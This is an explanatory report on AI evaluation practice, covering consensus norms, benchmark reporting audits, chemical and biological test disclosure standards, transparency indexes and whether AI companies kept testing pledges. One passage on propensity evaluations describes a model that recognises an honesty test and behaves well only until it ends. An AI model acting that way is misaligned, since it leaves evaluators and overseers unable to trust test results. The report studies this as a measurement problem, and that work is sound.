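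Under the eight areas of consensus, evaluators must always state their objective, and must explain their reasoning if they use results to support claims about the real world. This suggests that a developer could omit a risk model if it publishes a chemistry score as a measure of knowledge. If it cites the same score as evidence that a model is safe to release, it should have to explain how the score relates to the danger.

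### How much testing is enough?

Following the guidance would take a small firm months. The Network says it doesn't know which steps evaluators with few resources should put first, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. It refers these evaluators to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a *Science* article by Carlos Mougan and colleagues, which argues for weighing the burden of an evaluation against its effectiveness.

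The careful firm can do this with its own numbers. Suppose it has money left to make the comparison with the virologists more precise. Buying 900 more questions would reduce the standard error of the gap from 5.4 points to about 4.9. Testing 60 more virologists would reduce it to about 4.1, if the error in their average comes mainly from how few were tested. More questions may be easier to buy, but testing more virologists would do more to answer the ministry's question.

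A developer could call any inconvenient test disproportionate to avoid running it. It has a reason to overrate the burden, because it pays for the test while other people bear most of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. The burden is also a poor excuse for omitting the number of questions, the settings or a confidence interval, which take little time to report. It is a better reason to skip a volunteer study of a model that fails every easy test. Similarly, ISED would expect more disclosure for systems with greater potential impact.

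### Public methods and secret questions

Openness lets others repeat a test and find its faults, while secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and dangerous details away from people who might use them. Reuel and colleagues and ISED weigh these aims differently. BetterBench rewards a benchmark for making its questions, or the mechanism that generates them, accessible, whereas ISED opposes releasing any benchmark in full. The private virology set would lose points under BetterBench for its secrecy, even though that secrecy makes its scores more trustworthy.

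ISED doesn't specify how much to withhold, but suggests that only a large share will do much good, because developers can use released questions to generate similar training material. A small private set can also miss a good deal of contamination for statistical reasons. Suppose an evaluator publishes 240 of 300 questions, keeps 60 private and compares a model's scores on the two parts. If the model would otherwise score about 50% on both, its public score would have to be about 14 points higher before the evaluator could be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. With 150 questions in each part, the required difference falls to about 11 points.

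Evaluators can still publish much about a secret test. ISED suggests that they describe how they created and checked the questions, and possibly add artificial examples. The virology firm could also publish its prompt template and the results of its check on the grader. Outsiders could then judge the method but not find errors in particular questions.

For that, a trusted body would need access to the questions. NIST's blind-testing programme plays a related role. According to PYMNTS, the agency plans to expand it in four phases and has warned against drawing strong conclusions from early results based on a few datasets. With an outside custodian, the public still has to trust someone, but no longer has to rely on the developer's word alone.

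NIST's draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and Princeton's researchers want it to be a precondition for serious evaluations of agents' safety. They used transcripts to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in a customer service test. Publishing virology transcripts would be reckless, so the evaluator would have to share those privately too.

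### Fixed templates and whole systems

A fixed report template makes omissions obvious and reports easy to compare line by line. But participants in the Network's talks pointed out that evaluations can vary widely. For example, the number of questions and the temperature setting are relevant to a multiple-choice test but not to an expert's week-long attack on a model's safeguards. ISED supports templates as long as they stay flexible.

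One solution is to fix the headings and let the details vary with the type of test. Staufer and colleagues do roughly this. Their template always has headings for the auditor, scope, method, access, process integrity and review, but for the method they refer evaluators to specialised advice such as BetterBench. If evaluators also had to explain anything they left blank, a developer couldn't use this flexibility to leave out an embarrassing detail.

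The Network's members agree that evaluators should test products built on models as whole systems, but they don't agree on how. Testing the model alone is cheaper, and one result can inform decisions about hundreds of products. It may also be the only option before any product exists. But a system's tools and filters can change what users get. The virology model might do better with a search tool, while a good filter might make it almost useless to the person described in the threat model.

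Singapore's institute recommends testing systems in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. NIST's August draft likewise favours tailored assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with a single test for every purpose. A hospital will probably learn more about its own chatbot from tailored tests, but they make it harder to compare that chatbot with another hospital's. Evaluators who need both kinds of information will have to run a common model test as well as a tailored one.

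### Why benchmarks came first

Smith, describing NIST's draft, notes that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, stable and easy to check. These qualities also make agreement easier. If two institutes disagree about a score, they can exchange code and rerun the test. They don't have to settle what counts as dangerous behaviour or recruit human subjects.

The Network warns evaluators that automation can lead them to measure what a machine can score instead of what they want to know. The same pressure affects the Network's own effort to reach consensus. Its members have written detailed rules for the kind of test that is easiest to standardise, but have postponed several kinds that matter more to decisions about danger.

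Agents are the closest to being covered by the agreed practices. NIST's draft includes them, and the Network says many of its practices apply to them. But evaluators of agents also need rules for the software around the model and the sealed environment the agent acts in. For those rules, the July guidance refers readers to other documents, including one from METR.

Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. It is hard for a model to fake a high score on a knowledge test, but a model that recognises a test of honesty could behave well only until the test ends. Evaluators can't easily agree on what to conclude from a good result until they can measure whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so, which the Network calls an open line of research.

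Red teaming results depend on the skill and patience of the people who attack the model. If they find no weakness, they may just have stopped too early. PREP-Eval's general planning steps can apply to red teaming, and it includes a worked example in which testers look for prompts that make an older model state falsehoods. But the steps can't establish how many hours of failed attacks are enough.

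Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources such as a search engine. This is the kind of study the health ministry wanted from the start. Suppose 20% of volunteers can solve a harmless laboratory problem with a search engine and 40% can with the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the ministry would need about 80 people in each group, whereas the testing firm could run its 300 questions in an afternoon.

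The Network's July guidance leaves these studies to RAND's suggestions. NIST has since started to fill the gap. On 24 November 2026 it published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments on a first draft until 22 February 2027. ("SI" apparently stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now lists among its topics.)

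## Do published evaluations follow the agreed practices?

If a developer starts publishing margins of error a year after an expert panel recommends them, the recommendation may have persuaded the company. But a customer may also have asked for the figures, or new software may have started calculating them automatically. To credit the recommendation with the change, a researcher needs to know how often developers published margins of error before and after it. The researcher also needs a comparison group of developers the recommendation didn't reach, and has to rule out other explanations.

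The comparison group matters because reporting may be improving everywhere. Take some invented figures. Developers that endorsed a norm go from giving margins of error for 20% of their results to 50%, while developers that didn't endorse it go from 20% to 40%. The estimated effect of the norm is then

(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 percentage points

and not 30. Even 10 would be too high if the companies that endorsed the norm were already planning to improve faster than the rest.

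Two audits of face recognition software, described in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), came close to meeting these conditions. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested those three companies and also tested Amazon and Kairos. The first three had reduced the differences considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had differences about as large as the first three had in 2017. A general advance in the technology would probably have helped all five, so the first audit more likely explains the improvement. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out even worse and improved too.

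Those audits tested the products themselves, whereas most studies of AI evaluations examine only what evaluators publish about their tests. Published reports can improve while the tests stay the same, for example when a developer starts stating how many questions it asked. A test can also improve without readers knowing, as when a developer doubles the number of questions but doesn't report it.

### What 102,000 published results leave out

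*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, reports the largest check on published results, mainly using data from Every Eval Ever. On 4 June 2026, their collection held about 102,000 results contributed by 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

They first asked whether an outsider would know enough to run each test again. They sorted the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model on one benchmark under one scoring rule. Each entry had to include the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. Entries for agent tests also had to include the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of all entries, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent entry included the plan or the limits.

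Both settings can change a score, but reporting them is a minimal requirement. An entry can be complete without giving the random seed or the hardware, so even a complete entry may not be enough to reproduce a result exactly.

The missing settings are weaker evidence about the quality of the tests, because an evaluator can run an excellent test and publish only the score. An empty field also doesn't prove that the evaluator never disclosed the setting. Many of the results come from leaderboards, and whoever copied a score may have omitted settings given in the appendix of the original report. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the results in their collection probably differ systematically from those outside it.

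They also compared developers with third parties on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the third parties' entries contained 16.6%. Because the pairs were the same, the gap can't arise merely because developers favour different tests. It may partly reflect how the results reached the database. Conversion programs can take settings from a harness's records, which outside evaluators may be more likely to share. A developer's score may come from an announcement that gives only a percentage. The gap shows that people who use the database can't recover the developers' settings, but it doesn't show that developers test less carefully.

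For the second measure, which concerns the benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues listed 28 fields a reader might need, including what the benchmark is meant to measure, how it is scored and its known limitations. The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of the 28 fields.

The 10.7% median depends heavily on software that reads papers and dataset pages and writes summary cards for benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the entries for OpenAI's GPT-5, the 64 benchmarks with cards were 93% complete, and the others 11%. Since two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no card, the median was bound to fall in the low group. It may therefore reflect how many benchmarks the software has covered more than how well people documented them, although some benchmarks may lack a card because there was little documentation to read.

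The third measure is how many organisations reported each result. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one did, so readers can't check the score against another organisation's. Many results came from organisations other than the developer, including 186 of the 213 for GPT-5. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

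When several organisations report scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the scores often differ. The audit found 181 cases in which several organisations had comparable scores, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The rate of disagreement falls to 7.2% if one counts all pairs with more than one reporter, not just those with comparable scores. The threshold also doesn't account for chance variation, which can be large on a short test. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the matching software identified only 77.4% correctly, so some of the conflicting scores may belong to different benchmarks.

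*Evaluation Cards* supplies only a baseline by the standards of the face recognition audits. It dates from about four months after NIST's draft and the international network's list of consensus areas, and many of the results are older than both. Reuel and colleagues want to track completeness over time, and they could start by comparing their existing records of tests run before and after a particular norm appeared. If the later records are more complete, they would still have to check that the improvement didn't come from better conversion software.

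They also warn that developers may present a complete record as proof of a rigorous test, and they assign no grades partly for that reason. A developer could fill in every field for a benchmark that doesn't measure what it claims to.

### A standard for tests of chemical and biological misuse

A model report can explain a test at much greater length than a database entry can. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The team, from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It also wrote examples of good answers and a three-page template, because developers often produce these reports under severe time pressure.

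STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there are and how the graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which model version took the test and which safeguards were active |
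| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts scored, or why the developer didn't test any |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, three concern human graders and three concern automated ones. An assessor scores each test separately on the first five groups and scores the interpretation once for the whole report. A developer partly satisfies a criterion by supplying everything on a list of minimum elements, and fully satisfies it by also supplying all or most of a longer list.

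Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The developer then gets credit for the information without making it public.

McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard assesses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer that discloses how many questions its test had meets the criterion for test size, whether the number is ten or a thousand. Readers can then see that a score from only ten questions is weak evidence.

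### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, three members of the team applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams, which could object before the scores became final.

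At least one report fully met each of eight of the 23 criteria in the summary, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

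Some of the criteria allow a direct comparison. The first two rows of the table concern the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. All three companies used a version of this test.

| Criterion | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
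| An example question from any benchmark | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Reed and colleagues see the first two rows as easy opportunities for improvement, since each company had left out something that a competitor had managed to publish. The omission in Google DeepMind's report affected how alarming the results looked. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added scores from human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison is only approximate.)

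OpenAI's choice of virology test hid a difference between o3 and its predecessor, o1. OpenAI asked for a single correct option on each question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. OpenAI did state which version it had used. A fuller explanation might have warned readers that the easier version could hide progress, but finding the nine-point difference required running a better test.

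Anthropic's report didn't show any of the 33 questions in its private set about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan several steps ahead. If a model gets about half of the 33 questions right, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly 17 percentage points either way.

The seven criteria that nobody met may be harder to adopt. Developers may worry that an example question will help an attacker or leak into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that developers can black out the sensitive parts, as OpenAI has done before, and that one question reveals little. Details of elicitation may be commercially valuable. Stating in advance what would change the conclusion could commit a company to an awkward decision. Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark, but it doesn't explain how results above and below the thresholds would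 combine into a judgment about risk. Some members of the Evals Consensus panel may have shared the worry about commitment, since public preregistration was one of the practices the panel did not agree on.

Elicitation was poorly documented elsewhere too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers. Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing versions of their models without safety training, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Two others did not mention doing this, and three reported no dangerous capability tests at all. OpenAI's scoring rules also varied by subject. On biology questions it took the most common of 32 answers, but it counted a hacking task as a success if any of 12 attempts worked, which can give a much higher score than a single attempt.

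### Has STREAM changed anything?

All three model reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison by Reed and colleagues is a baseline and can't show whether the standard has had any effect. No one seems to have scored 2026 model reports since then, and it is unclear whether any developer uses STREAM as a checklist.

It is hard to tell from other ratings whether Anthropic now discloses more about its biology tests than it did in May 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and misalignment, but that praise concerns different tests and uses different criteria.

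Scoring the same three companies' latest reports against the same criteria would show whether they had changed, but not why. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were already becoming more detailed, and new laws now require some disclosure. Comparing different sections of the reports could help separate STREAM's effect from these other causes, because its first version covers only chemistry and biology, while the reports often also describe tests of hacking ability. If the biology sections have improved much more than the hacking sections, a general trend or a law that covers both subjects would not explain the difference well. This comparison would probably understate STREAM's effect. McCaslin and colleagues note that much of their advice applies to other subjects, so a company that followed it for biology might also follow it for hacking.

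Scorers would also need to track which tests developers stop reporting, because a developer could raise its average by leaving out the results of its worst-documented tests. Readers would then know less than before.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies on transparency more than once. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its main model. Most of the points are for information about matters other than evaluations, such as training data, energy use and customers.

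| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | The companies | The companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

About two-thirds of the 21-point rise in 2024 came from new information that companies revealed when the researchers asked for it. In 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked each company to fill in a report and published the answers. Bommasani and colleagues found that the companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which was worth 14.2 points.

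The other seven points or so may come from changes in which companies took part, disclosures that companies made for other reasons, and information that the researchers missed in 2023. Missed information could account for a substantial part of them. An AI agent that the team tried out for the 2025 edition found material that the human searchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company.

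AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model that the researchers scored, and its score rose by 50 points, while OpenAI's rose by one. So publishing scores and asking directly for specific facts can get some companies to reveal more, at least while the researchers are asking.

The 2024 edition allows a rough comparison, because eight of its developers had been scored in the first edition and six had not. The six newcomers scored only about one point lower on average, whereas in the face recognition audits, newcomers did much worse than the companies from the first round. This suggests that being scored in 2023 made little lasting difference, and that the request for a report mattered more. The evidence is weak, though, because anyone could read the criteria after October 2023, and because a slightly larger share of the newcomers (three of six, against three of eight) had released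 their models openly, which tends to go with higher scores.

The average then fell by 17 points in the 2025 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had made several of the indicators stricter, so companies did not necessarily become less open. For example, a company previously earned a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Stanford Report (2025), the university's news service, also mentions the change of criteria when it gives the lower average.

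The mix of companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney took part for the first time and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of companies approached that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This probably lowered the scores, because a company knows better than an outsider where its information is. Even in 2025, companies' comments on their first scores, and the new disclosures that came with them, added almost ten points on average.

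But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't. The new, stricter criteria also applied to every company, so they can't easily explain on their own why some scores rose and others fell. IBM and Writer improved, while Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, even though both submitted reports in both years.

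The indicators on evaluations are more relevant here than the total. Wan and colleagues found the following among the 13 companies.

| What the company disclosed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
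| Which outside parties it had hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |

Almost every company published capability scores, which help to sell a model, but far fewer published risk results, which might be used against them in court. None adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, although the Evals Consensus panel's accepted practices include checking for this contamination. Some companies may have measured the overlap privately, but their customers can't know whether they did.

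There is little sign of progress on risk tests. In 2024, five of 14 developers evaluated unintended harms and four evaluated deliberate misuse. In 2025, four of 13 published the results of risk tests when they released their models. The questions were not identical in the two years, but the share stayed at roughly a third while the average score for everything else changed considerably.

### Do members and signatories disclose more?

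Members of the Frontier Model Forum did not stand out for disclosure in the 2025 edition, as they might have if industry agreement improved it. The five members it covered (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. They averaged about 38 points, compared with about 42 for the other eight companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

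Forum members also disclose similar information. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates this, and there is little need to assume it does, because Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88. Companies that sell similar products to similar customers may make similar choices without coordinating.

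Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored an average of 11.2 points higher than those that hadn't, counting xAI, which signed only part of it, as a signatory. The code can hardly be the cause, because it took effect in August 2025 and the scored reports were prepared in May and June. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The gap also depends on a few companies. Removing IBM, a signatory that scored 95, shrinks it to about 4 points. Also removing AI21 Labs, the highest-scoring non-signatory, widens it to about 12.

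The 2025 scores could still become useful evidence about the code, because they describe signatories and non-signatories just before it took effect and so give a good baseline for what each group does afterwards. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so there are no later scores to compare with yet. The next edition would have to use the same indicators and gather information in the same way for the comparison to be informative.

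## Do AI companies keep the voluntary promises they make about testing?

AI companies have made two large sets of pledges that cover testing, one to the White House in 2023 and one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. These pledges have named signatories, so outsiders can look for evidence that each company did what it promised, whereas a norm that experts accept binds nobody in particular.

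### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, with help from outside experts, and to publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety evaluations. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and to protect their model weights, the files needed to run a model, from theft.

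Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). The average was 53.3%.

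| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The score for labelling is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks without doing anything. The eight that do make them averaged about 84%. For weight security, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because they give Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Weight security has the lowest average on either figure.

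All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Seven published evidence that they had red-teamed their own models, and eight published evidence that outsiders had done so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks the pledge lists, which include weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, but a company can keep one without publishing proof. Only the commitment on public reporting required the signatories to publish anything. A company that shares test results with a government may not be free to reveal them, and one that watches for spies among its staff has good reason to keep the details secret. The score for weight security therefore probably understates what companies did. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the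 three points for it, so some disclosure must be possible.

Scores were low on rewards for reporting flaws, and half the companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse for this, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Salesforce pointed to its existing scheme for reporting software flaws, but got no credit because it hadn't said that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The method can also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a step in the right direction even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. All 16 companies also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same US government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there.

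The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. But six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the time of the scoring, and they took the top six places. Inflection, the only one outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early therefore doesn't seem to have helped much by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the automated searches covered actions from the start of 2023, so some of the credited work may have been done before the pledges.

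The vague wording of the commitments made scoring difficult. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.5, compared with almost 0.9 in the Evals Consensus literature review. If two careful readers often disagree about whether a company has kept a promise, the company can easily claim that it has.

### The Seoul commitments

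In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Unlike the White House pledge, the commitments had a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit in France, which meant by 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The companies also agreed on what the frameworks should cover, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They would assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model had crossed them. If they could not keep the risk below a threshold, they would not develop or release the model. They could change their approach if they published their reasons.

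Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the 16 signatories, had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve published policies, including two from Magic and Nvidia, which had not signed in Seoul.

The other ten frameworks came from original signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four original signatories that had published no framework: Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Three companies had met the pledge's main requirement before they signed. Of the 13 that had not, seven went on to meet it, though some of them might have published a framework without the pledge.

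The Midas Project, a civil society group that tracked the pledge, was stricter and found that most of the 16 companies had missed at least one part of it, according to a press release from EIN Presswire (2025). It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, although METR lists frameworks from both Meta and xAI.

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that it contains much about evaluations. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve for common elements.

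| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds based on a model's capabilities | 9 |
| When or how often to run evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Five of the twelve companies therefore made no commitment on elicitation. This doesn't breach the Seoul pledge, which didn't mention elicitation. Signatories could also define their thresholds by something other than capabilities. But they promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't control, and several frameworks lack conditions for halting at least one of the two.

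The research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51% overall, with 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but much of what SaferAI wants from their testing rules isn't yet in any framework.

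Those scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since the older industries have had decades of practice. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, not what they did. A more basic problem, which Stelling and colleagues found, is that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major decisions such as pausing development. People outside a company can't tell whether it has broken a promise to consider something.

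### Late access and late reports

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give UK AISI this access. Some have since done so. The Future of Life Institute records that UK AISI tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026.

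Some model reports have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

Both explanations rely on gaps in the pledges. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could leave out a release it considered less advanced. The Seoul signatories set a deadline for their frameworks but none for reporting on each new model. People who start using a model on its first day need the test results then, even if the company calls the model "experimental".

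### Testing and outside review in 2026

The most recent broad check is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it has its own policy views. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably oppose that ban and still test its models well.

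Staff at the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones. Readers can therefore check the evidence but can't tell how a particular fact affected a grade.

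On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) failed. The four companies with the highest grades had all let outsiders test their flagship models before release. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing, and the institute found no evidence of any for xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

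Testing before release can still come too late to inform a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI reported that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model. Anthropic had run such trials for its previous version, Opus 4.6, but relied on cheaper methods for Opus 4.7.

The institute also looked for independent reviews of the companies' own safety evaluations and recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine. This finding covers only the flagship models' documents, so such reviews may still have taken place. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and part of the company's wider risk report from February.

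Companies can object that an index based on disclosure misses what they do privately. Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025, when an earlier edition came out, that such ratings did not account for all its safety work. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies report truthfully, so its grades could be too generous.

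The index also shows that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework 16 months after the Seoul pledge's deadline. Anthropic and Meta described most of their frameworks as fully in operation, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still putting theirs into practice. The companies that had implemented the most had also begun to withdraw one of their most demanding promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

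Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause training of more powerful models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

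Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment. The Future of Life Institute describes its replacement as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and also covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review.

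Anthropic gave two main reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. It had hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks, but this hadn't happened. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports.

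In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the retreat as a broken promise, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. One of the institute's reviewers said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

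Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, because a lone pause would not stop anyone else. But the company had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Still, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had always said it would update the policy. The company also withdrew the promise openly rather than breaking it in secret, although people who had relied on it lost the same protection either way.

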